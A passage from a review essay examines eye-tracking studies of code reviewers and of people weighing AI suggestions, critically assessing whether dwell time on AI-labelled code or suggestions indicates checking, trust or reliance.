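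The students tended to read quickly through the program from top to bottom and then concentrate on a few lines. They looked at 72.8% of the lines in the first 30% of the review time. Uwano and colleagues called this first reading the scan and defined its length as the time a student took to look at 80% of the lines. When the scan took less than 0.8 times the average, the student needed up to 2.5 times the average time to find the defect. Students found the defect faster than average after a longer scan. Uwano and colleagues suggest that a careful scan helps reviewers identify suspicious places, while a hasty one leaves them stuck on lines without defects.

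The direction of this result is interesting because the time taken to find the defect includes the scan, so all else being equal, a longer scan should increase that time.

But the evidence is thin. Uwano and colleagues had 27 usable recordings from five people, and they report neither a correlation coefficient nor a significance test. One or two weak reviewers who scanned hastily and searched slowly could have produced the whole pattern. Reviewers differ a lot in skill. In an experiment by Thelin and colleagues, which Uwano and colleagues cite, people who used the same review method differed much more than the methods did. A later journal article by Uwano's group, *Exploiting Eye Movements for Evaluating Reviewer’s Performance in Software Review*, also covers 30 reviews of six programs by five people, so it appears to describe the same experiment.

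The measure is also ambiguous. A student could take a long time to reach 80% of the lines because she was reading everything carefully, or because she stopped to study a suspicious loop near the top for a minute before reading the rest. Both ways of reading would get the same score, although the second is the opposite of a full first pass.

Another group, Sharif, Falcone and Maletic (2012), repeated the experiment with more participants and a wider range of skill in *An eye-tracking study on the role of scan time*. Chandrika and Amudha, who summarize the replication in *An Eye Tracking Study to Understand the Visual Perception Behavior*, report that it found a significant correlation between scanning and the time needed to find the defect. However, the experts in the replication performed better than the novices and had shorter scans. A long scan may well help a particular reviewer, but it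 isn't evidence that the reviewer is skilled.

What a reviewer reads probably matters more than how long she takes to read it. Smith and colleagues cite work by Bednarik and Tukiainen in which more experienced programmers read more areas of the code, but in less depth. A reviewer can easily read 80% of a 20-line program, but not of a program with about 1.4 million lines, like one in Smith and colleagues' experiment. In a typical attempt, their participants looked at 23 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) and spent three quarters of their fixations on five or six of them. Successful attempts covered somewhat fewer lines and functions than unsuccessful ones, though neither difference was statistically significant. The advice to read everything first therefore applies to short files and short AI-written answers, but in a large program the reviewer has to choose what to read.

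The scan findings are also limited because Uwano and colleagues measured how quickly students found a defect they knew was there. A reviewer who isn't sure that anything is wrong may scan the whole file, see nothing suspicious and stop.

### Time on the faulty line

People who look longer at a faulty line may be more likely to notice the fault. Khojah and colleagues cite Chandrika and co-workers for a correlation between how long reviewers fixate on buggy code and how many bugs they find. Most of the published studies behind this idea compare people with different levels of skill.

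Chandrika and Amudha analysed the gaze of 42 people (28 learners, 10 novices and four experts) as they searched two short programs for errors with no time limit. The experts found significantly more of the errors. They also differed significantly from the other groups in how many times they fixated on the faulty lines, but not in the total time they spent on those lines (p = 0.88 against novices, p = 0.71 against learners). Chandrika and Amudha still conclude, partly from maps of where people looked, that the experts spent more time on the faulty lines than on other lines.

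Chandrika and Amudha's null result is weak evidence because a study with four experts could miss all but a very large difference in dwell time. They also left out two other experts, who had found the errors too quickly for the software to identify fixations. These two may have been the best reviewers in the study, and they would have had some of the shortest dwell times.

Chandrika, Amudha and Sudarsan (2018), in *Recognizing eye tracking traits for source code review*, compared people with and without programming skills in an industrial setting. The traits they list for the skilled group include wider coverage of the code and attention to faulty lines and comments. Someone who can't program has little reason to stop at a faulty line, so this difference doesn't show that programmers would find more bugs by looking at each line for longer.

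Smith and colleagues provide better evidence because all of their participants could program in the language. In many failed attempts, the participant looked at a faulty line, at least briefly, but did not recognise it as the cause. The pilots who fixated the wrong autopilot mode failed in much the same way. In successful attempts, participants often spent more time on the faulty line or returned to it several times. One participant first read a faulty line after about seven minutes, read other code for another eleven, and then gave the right answer.

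Successful participants also re-read more in general. Smith and colleagues found that 58.6% of fixations in the more successful attempts fell on a word or symbol the person looked at more than once, compared with 50.7% in the less successful ones, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations (p = 0.003). Successful participants' fixations were also closer together on the screen. Re-reading the code distinguished success from failure much better than the total amount of looking did. Uwano and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern in students, who often glanced back to where the program declared a variable or last used it. Neither habit was significantly related to how well the students did, but with so few of them, the study could easily have missed a link.

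Some of the extra looking in successful attempts is probably a result of finding the defect. Programmers who suspect a line go back to check it. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, they also had to type the line's number into a box, and most people would look at the line again to do that. One participant returned to the faulty line at the end of the session and then wrote it down as the answer. To find out whether the looking came before the suspicion, researchers would have to count only the gaze up to the moment the person first suspected the line, which gaze data don't mark.

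Skill may also explain part of the difference. Smith and colleagues point out that some participants did worse on most bugs, so the successful and unsuccessful attempts came partly from different people. Comparing the same programmer's successes and failures on equally hard bugs would be more convincing.

Even a strong link between finding a bug and time spent looking at the faulty line would be of little use to someone supervising ordinary reviews. Researchers can measure that time because they know which line is faulty, either because they planted the fault or because someone later fixed it. A supervisor looking at the gaze record of a new review doesn't know where the faults are, so she can't tell which long looks fell on one.

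## How do programmers look at code they believe an AI wrote?

Many programmers now review code that a large language model wrote, and their beliefs about its author could change how closely they read it. Those who distrust AI may look harder, while those who have found it usually right may look less, as pilots with reliable alerts did with their gauges. Eye-tracking studies have found both patterns. Programmers reviewing a block of code labeled as AI-written look at it for longer, but programmers who receive AI suggestions as they type never look at about half of them.

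AI-written code differs from human-written code in style and typical mistakes. Researchers therefore isolate the effect of belief by showing people the same code and changing only who they say wrote it.

### The same code with and without a label

Khojah and colleagues took Python code from two popular open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021 to ensure that people had written all of it. The researchers cut it down to four files of about 77 lines and presented each as a pull request, which is a proposed change that a colleague has to approve. The 32 participants came from 20 organisations and had worked in the software industry for seven years on average. They had up to ten minutes per file and no tests to run. The researchers asked them to imagine a company that let its staff use a fictional chatbot called CodeForgeAI, provided they labelled its code.

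The areas of interest were seven segments of code, each 2 to 25 lines long. Each participant saw labels in two of the four files. The researchers rotated the labels so that every segment had a label for some participants and not for others. Differences in the code itself therefore can't explain the result.

The statistical model estimated that participants looked at labelled segments for about 39% longer in total, with a 95% credible interval of 9% to 75% (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right). On the model's logarithmic scale, the estimate was 0.33 and the interval was 0.09 to 0.56. The effect varied between segments. Reviewers spent about 15 seconds on a six-line segment with nested conditions, and five seconds more when it had a label. On the 25-line segment, the label added 15 seconds, or 60%. On very short segments, it made practically no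 difference.

Khojah and colleagues conclude that the extra time grows with the code's complexity. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from seven segments that also differed in length and came from different files. The intervals for individual segments are also wide.

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. One engineer said, "Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code." Even these participants tended to give the labelled parts some extra attention. The other 12 had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and poor style, so they checked things like readability and consistency with the rest of the code. Those who trusted it less checked the logic. One test manager trusted AI more than people to get the logic right, but still spent longer on labelled files.

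Extra dwell time on AI code therefore isn't a sign of distrust or of any one kind of checking. A reviewer comparing variable names can look at a faulty calculation for a long time without working through it.

### What the label added

The label was a highlighted block of comment lines above the code that gave the chatbot's name, the date and time, and the prompt supposedly used to generate the code. If the researchers had counted looks at the label as looks at the code, some of the extra time would have been spent reading the label.

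Khojah and colleagues don't state whether they left out looks at the label, but they probably did. The segment lengths they list match the code without the comment lines, and their plots of individual gaze paths mark the prompt and the code separately. The result for short segments also suggests that they left these looks out. One prompt read "Write conversion formula in python for interval celsius to kelvin". Silent readers of English read 175 to 300 words a minute (Su, Brasser and colleagues, 2026, *From Tokens to Structure*), so those ten words take two to three and a half seconds, and the name and date take a little more. If that time had counted, it should have stood out most in the segments of two and four lines, unless reviewers skipped the label there.

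Even if the label was outside the area of interest, it could still affect how long people looked at the code inside. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt in their review. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, looking back and forth between the two. Seven treated it as documentation, reading it first to learn what the code was for, and two did both.

The prompt therefore gave reviewers of the labelled code information that reviewers of the unlabelled code didn't have. The highlighting may also have drawn their eyes. Khojah and colleagues measured the combined effect of a highlighted block, a stated purpose and an AI author, so the belief that an AI wrote the code may account for only part of that effect. A header of the same size that named a colleague and described the task would have made a closer comparison.

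### More time, but the same scrutiny?

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. They measured time directly but inferred thoroughness from the length of saccades (the eye's jumps), taking short saccades as a sign of thorough review. The label had almost no effect on saccade length (0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10), which averaged between 85 and 110 pixels with or without it.

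Average saccade length can't support this conclusion, because it doesn't change when somebody reads the code again. Suppose a reviewer reads a function in 30 saccades that average 100 pixels, then reads it again in the same way. Her fixation time doubles, but her average saccade is still 100 pixels. When Smith and colleagues tracked programmers hunting for bugs, re-reading was also the habit that best distinguished success from failure. Careful re-reading would produce 60 per cent more time with unchanged saccades, but so would being stuck or distracted.

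Researchers disagree about what short saccades mean. Bertram, Hong and colleagues expected them from reviewers who distrust the code and search it inefficiently (*Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, 2020). Huang, Leach and colleagues interpret long saccades as a sign that something meaningful drew the eye from a distance (*Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, 2020). Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis associate short saccades with novices, who read line by line because they can't yet pick out the important parts (*GazeCopilot*, 2025). If Elfares and colleagues are right, a reviewer whose saccades got shorter might be struggling. Su and colleagues warn that the same eye movements can reflect different mental processes depending on the task.

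Elfares and colleagues tracked the gaze of 25 developers reading messy code. When a developer's gaze passed certain thresholds, such as an average fixation longer than 241 ms, the researchers' software sent the coding assistant GitHub Copilot a message that the developer was finding the code difficult, with a request to improve it. Developers understood the resulting code better than code Copilot had improved from their own written prompts (p = 0.012) or from a fixed message reporting every kind of difficulty (p = 0.014). The gaze data therefore probably contained some information about difficulty, although the fixed message may have done worse because it made Copilot rewrite too much.

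If long fixations do indicate difficulty, some of the extra time in Khojah and colleagues' experiment may have come from reviewers finding the AI-labelled code harder to understand. One participant, a game developer, said he would assume a human had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but the same complexity in an AI-written function would just look odd.

### A human name or a machine name

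Bertram and colleagues came closer to varying only the stated author. Ten students each reviewed six patches, small code changes that fix a bug, from a large Java charting program. Each patch came with a bug report that named the patch's author as either a human developer or jGenProg, a program that repairs code automatically. The researchers assigned these names at random, regardless of who had written the patch, and the two versions of the report were otherwise identical.

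| | Machine name | Human name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per review | 348 s | 350 s |
| Number of fixations | 353 | 339 |
| Average fixation | 254 ms | 232 ms |
| Average saccade | 102 pixels | 104 pixels |
| Patches accepted | 60% | 52% |
| Correct decisions | 65% | 60% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the students seemed to divide their time differently. They looked more at the code around the fix when the patch had a human name on it, and more at the unit tests (small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results) when it had a machine name.

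A reviewer who reads the tests is consulting evidence, and Bertram and colleagues give a good reason to do so with machine patches. Automatic repair programs often produce patches that pass the available tests without fixing the underlying problem, so a reviewer needs to know what the tests cover. Bertram and colleagues also suggest that the students, who rated machine-labelled code as less readable, may have preferred to look at something else. In either case, a researcher who recorded only total dwell time would have concluded that the label made no difference. Khojah and colleagues cite this shift in attention to the tests, but they couldn't have seen one in their own experiment because they gave reviewers no tests.

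The shift is uncertain, however. Bertram and colleagues report p < 0.05 for it, but their F statistic of 2.149 on 1 and 5 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.2. They also report a significant separate test for time on the code. The study had ten students and 60 reviews, so the result is a reason to run a larger experiment.

Huang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Bertram's study, ran a larger experiment on whether people judge code by its author. Thirty-seven students reviewed 60 short pull requests while lying in a brain scanner. Before each one, they saw a picture of its supposed author, who was a man, a woman or a computer. The same code was attributed to different authors for different participants. On average, participants took 21.7 seconds to review code labelled as the computer's, the same as for code labelled as a man's, and 20.8 seconds for code labelled as a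 woman's. They accepted 78.0% of the pull requests attributed to the computer, 79.7% of those attributed to men and 84.4% of those attributed to women.

Each pull request stayed on screen for only 25 seconds, so reviewers had little chance to spend longer on code labeled as machine-written. Khojah and colleagues saw the label's effect most clearly on code that took more than 20 seconds to read. The acceptance rates are also hard to interpret, because a reviewer who rejects more machine-labeled code may be prejudiced or may be catching more errors. Huang and colleagues controlled for code quality by swapping the author labels, which points to prejudice, but they did not score whether individual decisions were right.

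### Suggestions that appear while typing

Reviewing a pull request is a separate task, but coding assistants such as Copilot also suggest code while the programmer is writing. The suggestion usually appears as grey text at the cursor, and the programmer can accept it with a keystroke or keep typing.

Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026), in *An Eye for AI*, tracked the gaze of 35 professional and student developers as they programmed with AI code suggestions. The developers never looked at about half of the suggestions. They looked at the rest for about 0.9 seconds on average and used fewer than a quarter of them.

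In 0.9 seconds, a programmer has time for two to four fixations. That is probably enough to see whether a suggestion is the line the programmer was about to type, but not enough to work through several lines of unfamiliar logic. This average doesn't show that programmers accept AI code almost unread, because it combines the suggestions they used with a much larger number that they didn't, and they can dismiss an irrelevant suggestion quickly. If developers dismissed four suggestions out of five after half a second and accepted the fifth after two and a half seconds, the average would be 0.9 seconds, although they looked at the code they accepted for almost three times as long. Only the looks at accepted code matter for over-reliance, and an average for all suggestions can't show how long those were.

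Developers can also read a suggestion carefully after they accept it, because the code stays in the file. A measure that stops at acceptance would miss this. Alakmeh and colleagues focus mainly on interruption, and argue that each suggestion breaks the developer's concentration, however briefly she looks at it.

Al Madi (2022), in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, measured gaze over whole programming sessions, so his data include later reading. Twenty-one students wrote parts of the game Minesweeper in Python, and 15 of them produced usable gaze data. Each student spent 20 minutes with Copilot and 20 minutes with another person. With the human partner, the student spent half the time typing (as the driver) and half watching and commenting (as the navigator). Al Madi treated every token (each word or symbol in the code) as a separate area of interest.

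| | With Copilot | As driver | As navigator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total time per token | 585 ms | 696 ms | 664 ms |
| Fixations per token | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| Lines of code, adjusted for session length | 19 | 11 | 15 |

Al Madi concludes that programmers give less visual attention to code that a model generated. His figures don't quite show this, because they cover all the code in a session, including what the student typed while working with Copilot. Comparing Copilot's tokens with the student's own tokens in the same session would have tested this more directly.

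Students also produced more code with Copilot, although the difference wasn't statistically significant by Al Madi's strict threshold. When there is more code, each token gets less time even if the programmer spends just as long reading. Multiplying the number of lines by the time per token gives a rough estimate of total reading time, which is highest for the Copilot sessions. Less time per token could still be a problem for someone checking the code, since any line could contain an error. Al Madi also observed some students accepting suggestions with little or no inspection, which is more direct evidence of over-reliance than the averages are.

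The way code arrives on the screen can change gaze even when beliefs about the author stay the same. Su and colleagues told all 53 participants that the study was about understanding AI-generated code, then had them read three short Java programs. One program appeared all at once, one appeared character by character, as in many chatbots, and one appeared in meaningful pieces, with the outline of each block first. Readers made fewer but longer fixations when the code appeared gradually. A researcher who compared a chatbot's answer as it appeared with a finished file by a human would therefore find a difference in gaze that might have nothing to do with trust.

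The size of this effect in real tools is unclear. Su and colleagues slowed the code to reading speed, one token every 200 to 340 ms, but they report that GPT-5 models produce about 99 tokens a second. Nobody can read code that quickly, so people who use these models probably read most of it after it has finished streaming.

### Does the extra looking catch errors?

Most of these studies describe attention but don't show whether it helped anyone find a mistake. The exception is *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which scored how many bugs people fixed and compared the scores with a gaze measure.

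| Study | Scored besides gaze | Compared gaze with errors caught? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Khojah and colleagues | Nothing (they planted faults but didn't score them) | No |
| Bertram and colleagues | Correct decisions to accept or reject | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Acceptance and response time | No |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | Use of suggestions | No |
| Al Madi | Complexity and readability of the code | No |
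| Tang and colleagues | Share of 12 bugs fixed | Yes, but the link was weak |

Tang and colleagues gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java projects in which Copilot had written some of the code. The researchers had worded their prompts so that Copilot would make typical mistakes, such as setting the colour of a lion's feathers in a zoo program. Participants had 20 minutes per project to find and repair the faults, and could run the programs and use Copilot themselves. The researchers told half of them at the start that Copilot had written the code. Of the other 14, who were told nothing, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised an AI wrote it.

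The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6% (p = 0.04). The informed group also fixated for longer, 254 seconds per project compared with 207 (p = 0.05), and reported more effort (p = 0.04). They spent less time on the instruction document, 49 seconds compared with 67. Several other differences, such as more frequent searching through the code, had p-values between 0.05 and 0.10. Tang and colleagues call these partially significant, but they compared the groups on so many measures that chance could easily have produced a few of them.

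Participants who knew about Copilot looked longer and fixed more, but looking longer may not be why they fixed more. They also used Copilot nearly twice as often (p = 0.09), which may have helped them repair the code. Participants in both groups ran their programs about seven times per project on average, and running a program can reveal some errors, such as a calculator's misplaced buttons, without reading the code. Knowing that Copilot wrote the code may also have helped people know what kind of mistake to expect. One participant described looking for a special meaning in some numbers, then finding that Copilot had copied them from the example in the task.

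Elfares and colleagues cite the worse results of the uninformed group in Tang and colleagues' study as an example of automation bias. That is hard to accept because most of the group didn't know a machine had written the code, so they couldn't have been deferring to it. If anything, the result suggests that labeling AI code helps people repair it. This agrees with Khojah and colleagues' finding that a label makes people look longer. However, Tang and colleagues' participants knew they had to fix faults, unlike someone reviewing an ordinary pull request.

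Tang and colleagues compared gaze directly with success using the ratio of time spent on the code to time spent on the comments, which contained the prompts. The informed group had the higher ratio, 0.233 compared with 0.179 (p = 0.09). The published description seems to invert the ratio, because it would mean that both groups spent more than four times as long on the comments as on the code. If the ratio is instead comment time divided by code time, it fits the researchers' conclusion that informed participants paid more attention to the prompts. They would then resemble the reviewers in Khojah and colleagues' experiment who checked the code against the prompt.

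The ratio was only weakly correlated with how many bugs people fixed (r = 0.103), accounting for about 1% of the variance in success. The p-value of 0.066 is misleadingly low, because it is only possible if the calculation treated each person's attempts at the 12 bugs as separate observations. With one score per person, a correlation that small among 28 people would have a p-value of about 0.6.

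## Does a long look mean checking the AI or relying on it?

Someone who looks at an AI's answer for ten seconds could be checking it or about to accept it. When a reviewer looks longer at code with an AI label, most research on automation would support the guess that she distrusts it. Research on how people choose supports the opposite guess, because people tend to look longest at whatever they are about to pick.

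### Looking as a sign of distrust

Trust in automation usually means a person's attitude that a system will help her reach her goals, although she can't be certain it will and has something to lose if it doesn't. Researchers can't observe this attitude, so they ask people about it or infer it from what they do. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews these methods and classifies gaze as a physical form of verification, which means double-checking a system's actions or advice. When people look more often at the part of a display that shows what the automation is doing, researchers conclude that they trust it less.

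Driving experiments support this interpretation. In *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, people who reported more trust in an automated vehicle watched the road less and paid more attention to a side task. Their skin conductance, which rises with stress, was also lower. Drivers in a simulator tend to monitor the automation less often as their trust grows over a session.

Workload, as well as trust, can affect how much people check. Kohn and colleagues note that a busy operator may go along with a system because she has no time to do anything else, and they cite some evidence that operators with too little to do check as a matter of routine. Studies that inferred trust from the pattern of saccades, rather than the amount of looking, have had inconsistent results. Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing behavioural measures with a questionnaire.

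Measures of time are just as ambiguous, because a slow response can count as trust or distrust depending on what the person is responding to. When a system makes a recommendation, researchers usually take a quick decision as a sign of trust and a slow one as a sign that the person wants to think before complying. But when an alarm sounds on a task that the automation normally handles, they take a slow response as a sign of trust, because someone who leaves everything to the automation is unprepared to step in. The evidence on response times is mixed.

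### Looking at what one is about to choose

About a second before people choose between two things on a screen, their gaze tends to move towards the one they will pick. Psychologists call this the gaze cascade. One explanation is that looking at something makes people like it more, which makes them look at it more.

In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in people comparing AI-generated images. AI developers use choices like these as training data. Thirty people each saw 60 pairs of images, along with the text prompt the images were supposed to match. They chose one image from each pair, with no time limit and no instructions about what to look for, and then rated their confidence. They took 11 seconds on average.

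People looked at the image they chose for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13, and they returned to the chosen image more often. Their gaze was evenly divided until about a second before the key press, then began to shift toward the chosen image. When they pressed the key, they were looking at it about 80% of the time. A model that used only the location of the last fixation predicted the choice correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 68% for a model that used dwell time and other gaze measures but not the last fixation.

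Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial. But total dwell time includes the final second. If people looked only at the images during that second, and the chosen image's share of gaze rose steadily from 50% to 80%, it would have gained about 0.3 seconds on the other one. The difference over the whole trial was only 0.17 seconds, so people may have divided their gaze equally until they had nearly made up their minds.

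Someone who has decided to accept an AI's suggestion may well look at it once more before she clicks. That look would add to her dwell time even if she never checked it.

In the image experiment, people switched between the images 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. In 66% of trials, the number of switches correctly predicted whether they were confident, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing that they were unsure. Looking longer at one image, by contrast, went with choosing it.

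### Gaze on an AI's suggestion

Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, used a task with a right answer. Participants saw a picture of a structure made of 15 coloured cubes and worked out what it looked like from above or from below. They answered by colouring in squares on a four-by-four grid to the right of the picture. A grid to the left showed the AI's suggestion, but it stayed blank until the participant had clicked on four squares, which encouraged people to form their own opinion first. The view from below was much harder. In practice rounds without the AI, people got 99% of the squares right from above and 49% from below.

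Each participant did ten puzzles with an AI at one of three levels of accuracy. The researchers didn't tell anyone which level they had and gave no feedback on the answers. The analysis covers 347 trials from 35 people.

| | High accuracy | Medium accuracy | Low accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| Mistakes in the suggestions | None | One, in four of the ten puzzles | At least four in every puzzle |
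| Squares correct in the suggestions | 100% | 97.5% | 49% |
| Squares where the final answer matched the suggestion | 98% | 90% | 55% |
| Squares correct in the final answer | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| "I relied on the AI suggestion" (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| "I trusted the AI suggestion" (1 to 7) | 6.2 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Share of gaze on the suggestion, soon after it appeared | 13% | 12% | 12% |
| Share of gaze on the suggestion, towards the end | 18% | 18% | 14% |

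The last two rows cover the first and second halves of the time after the suggestion appeared. Each share is a proportion of the total fixation time on the suggestion, the picture and the person's own grid combined.

Cao and Huang compared this share with agreement, the proportion of the 16 squares on which the final answer matched the AI's. The correlation was r = 0.19 for both the view from below (p = 0.011) and the view from above (p = 0.012). Gaze was more closely related to how much people said they had relied on the AI (0.37 from below and 0.30 from above) and practically unrelated to how much they said they trusted it (0.04 and 0.07).

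The correlation with agreement accounts for less than 4% of the variation, though Cao and Huang call it strong. The p-values are also too low, as in Tang and colleagues' study, because the test treated each person's trials (about five per correlation) as independent. If 35 people had contributed one trial each, a correlation of 0.19 would have a p-value of about 0.27.

Agreement is a poor measure of reliance in this task. Someone who ignored the AI and solved every puzzle perfectly would match the high-accuracy suggestions on every square and the low-accuracy ones on about half. The participants matched them on 98% and 55% of squares, respectively. So most of the difference in agreement between the groups probably comes from how good the suggestions were, rather than how much people relied on them.

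People gave the suggestion a slightly smaller share of their gaze when it was wrong in every puzzle, but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). If looking at the suggestion measured reliance, the drop should have been much larger. Difficulty mattered more, with people giving the suggestion 17% of their gaze when the view was from below and 13% when it was from above (p < 0.001).

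*Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a similar result for covert attention, which can shift without eye movement. The study tested whether people pay more attention to images that an AI has apparently misclassified. Participants saw blue and red line drawings of two types, and the researchers estimated how people divided their attention between two drawings by asking which had appeared first. Drawings that were harder to classify attracted more attention, but drawings with a wrong label did not. People seem to attend more to difficult items, which helps them catch errors only in those items.

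### Copying, comparing and being persuaded

Copying can make gaze and agreement rise together. A person who copies a suggestion square by square looks at it, looks at their own grid, clicks until the colour matches and looks back for the next square. They look at the suggestion a lot and agree with it completely, whatever they think of the AI.

Cao and Huang prefer to explain the correlation as a gaze cascade, in which looking at the suggestion makes people like it more, so they look at it longer and end up agreeing with it. The correlation fits that explanation, but it would fit just as well if people were copying the suggestion. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to control how long people saw the suggestion or analyze what each person clicked after each look.

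Of the 24 participants who mentioned the AI when explaining their strategy, 18 said they solved the puzzle themselves and then compared their answer with the AI's. Gaze timing supports this for the easy view, where participants directed 9% of their gaze at the suggestion in the first half of the remaining time and about 17% in the second. With the harder view, the share was 17% in both halves, perhaps because more people consulted the suggestion while still working out the answer.

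Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, used the same 347 trials to predict agreement and share of gaze before the participant had finished. For agreement, their procedure selected shifts of gaze to the suggestion, particularly from the person's own grid, and the time spent looking at that grid. It also selected the length and difficulty of the task, familiarity with AI, and how well the person's early answer matched the suggestion. It did not select dwell time on the suggestion itself, which the earlier paper had proposed as the measure of reliance.

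Cao and colleagues report that their models give reliable predictions from halfway through the task, including for new users. This is probably too optimistic, because they chose the predictors using all the trials, including those they later used for testing, and kept any predictor with a p-value below 0.25. The early match with the suggestion also makes prediction easier, because squares that already match usually stay in the final answer.

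Cao and colleagues also measured how much each person's agreement with the AI and share of gaze on its suggestion varied from puzzle to puzzle. Agreement varied more with the less accurate AIs, but share of gaze varied about equally in all three groups (p = 0.96). They take this as a sign that reliance is complex and has several aspects. A simpler explanation is that gaze on the suggestion doesn't measure reliance.

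### What the person is looking at

Research on automation and research on choice seem to contradict each other mainly because they measured looks at different things. An automated car's output is its driving, and a driver who watches the road is looking at evidence of whether it drives well. The gauges in the simulated unmanned aircraft were also evidence. In the image and cube experiments, the researchers measured looks at the thing people might accept. Both findings can be true, because people can look more at the evidence when they distrust a system and more at a suggestion when they are about to take it.

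Measuring only how long people look at an AI's suggestion can mislead researchers. In an invented example, two people do a cube puzzle, and the AI's suggestion has one square in the wrong colour. After the suggestion appears, each person looks at the screen for 20 seconds.

| | Copier | Checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dwell on the suggestion | 4 s | 4 s |
| Dwell on the picture of the cubes | 1 s | 11 s |
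| Dwell on own grid | 15 s | 5 s |
| Moves between suggestion and picture | 1 | 10 |
| Moves between suggestion and own grid | 11 | 2 |
| Wrong square in the final answer | Yes | No |

The copier and the checker both give the suggestion 20% of their gaze and look at it about six times, so by Cao and Huang's measure they rely on the AI equally. But the copier fills in her grid from the suggestion and hardly looks at the cubes, while the checker compares the suggestion with the cubes, finds the wrong square and corrects it. Dwell time on the cubes and gaze shifts between areas distinguish the two.

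Another participant might solve the puzzle alone and then compare her grid with the suggestion, as most of the participants who described their strategy did. Her eyes go back and forth between the two grids just like the copier's, so a researcher also needs the record of clicks to tell them apart. The copier looks at a square in the suggestion before filling in her own, whereas this participant fills hers in first. If she finds a mismatch, what she does next matters most, because she may return to the picture to find out which answer is right or simply change hers to match the AI's.

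Long dwell time on the evidence can also be misleading. Everyone who solves a cube puzzle has to study the picture, even someone who ignores the AI, and that person may reject good advice without comparing it with anything. Eye movements between the AI's suggestion and the picture are a better sign that someone considered both.

Where people look can help distinguish checking from relying only if the AI's output and the evidence for it are in different places. In code review they largely overlap, so a long look at a function could be the check itself or the reading that comes before a careless approval. Drawing a separate area of interest around the function wouldn't show which. Looks at tests or a prompt are easier to interpret because these are separate from the code.

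### Measuring reliance by verification

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, built a model of reliance around verification. They recorded people's gaze during a monitoring task in which an AI suggested alarms. In such jobs, which include watching for drones, the operator has to decide quickly whether an alarm is real. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers who judge reliance only by the result of the task may overlook whether the operator verified the AI's message. When the AI is right, an operator who confirms every alarm at once gets the same score as one who checks.

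They define appropriate reliance as a suitable trade-off between deciding fast and verifying the AI's suggestions. This broadens the usual idea of over-reliance. By their definition, an operator could presumably rely too much on a correct alarm if she accepted it without looking at what had set it off. Under-reliance usually means rejecting correct output, but here it could also include an operator who keeps searching long after she has seen enough to confirm the alarm. Looking longer at the evidence is therefore not always better, because each extra second delays the response.

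Wu and colleagues found that gaze patterns related to verification distinguished appropriate reliance from both over-reliance and under-reliance, and influenced how well people did the task. In a second user study, their model reliably detected over-reliance and under-reliance while people were still working. They suggest that a system could use the model to decide when to send a warning.

Some of this follows from the definition, because if appropriate reliance requires a certain amount of verification, a measure of verification will separate the people who meet that requirement from those who don't. The link with performance is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how anyone defines reliance. The second study also makes the model more credible than Cao and colleagues' predictions, which they tested on the data they had used to choose their predictors.

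An alarm is an easy case for this approach because it usually refers to one event that the operator can find on the screen and confirm in a few looks. But a summary of a forty-page report makes dozens of claims, and the sentences that support or contradict them could be anywhere in the report. To tell whether a look at page 17 was a check, the researcher would need to know which claims page 17 bears on and whether the reader had just read one of them.

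## Does looking longer predict catching the AI's errors?

An employer who treats dwell time as a sign of care assumes that people who look longer catch more mistakes. To test this, researchers have to record how long people look and know which outputs are wrong. Few studies of AI advice have done both, so some of the best evidence comes from studies of doctors reading X-rays or weighing a colleague's opinion.

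Whether looking longer predicts catching errors depends on what people look at. Someone who never looks at the evidence will rarely catch an error that only the evidence reveals. In one small study, doctors who rejected a wrong suggestion had looked longer at the findings that contradicted it. Total looking time is a poor predictor, and people sometimes look longer at the errors they miss than at the ones they catch. Experiments suggest that hurrying people makes them follow wrong advice more often, but there is weaker evidence that slowing them down helps.

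### A colleague's wrong diagnosis

In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) tracked the gaze of 19 hospital doctors in training as they diagnosed 12 written cases. Each case appeared on screen with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The researchers told the doctors that the suggestions came from a colleague, so the study did not test AI advice.

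For every case, two experienced doctors marked in advance which phrases supported only the right diagnosis and which supported only the wrong one. In one case, a woman's pain had moved from her navel to the lower right of her abdomen, which fits appendicitis, the wrong suggestion. She was also having IVF treatment, which makes the right diagnosis, a twisted ovary, more likely.

| Suggestion | Doctor's diagnosis | Cases | Dwell on findings for the right diagnosis | Dwell on findings for the wrong diagnosis | Total time |
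| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 64 | 4.0 s | 3.2 s | 69 s |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 3.9 s | 3.4 s | 68 s |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 6.3 s | 2.8 s | 86 s |
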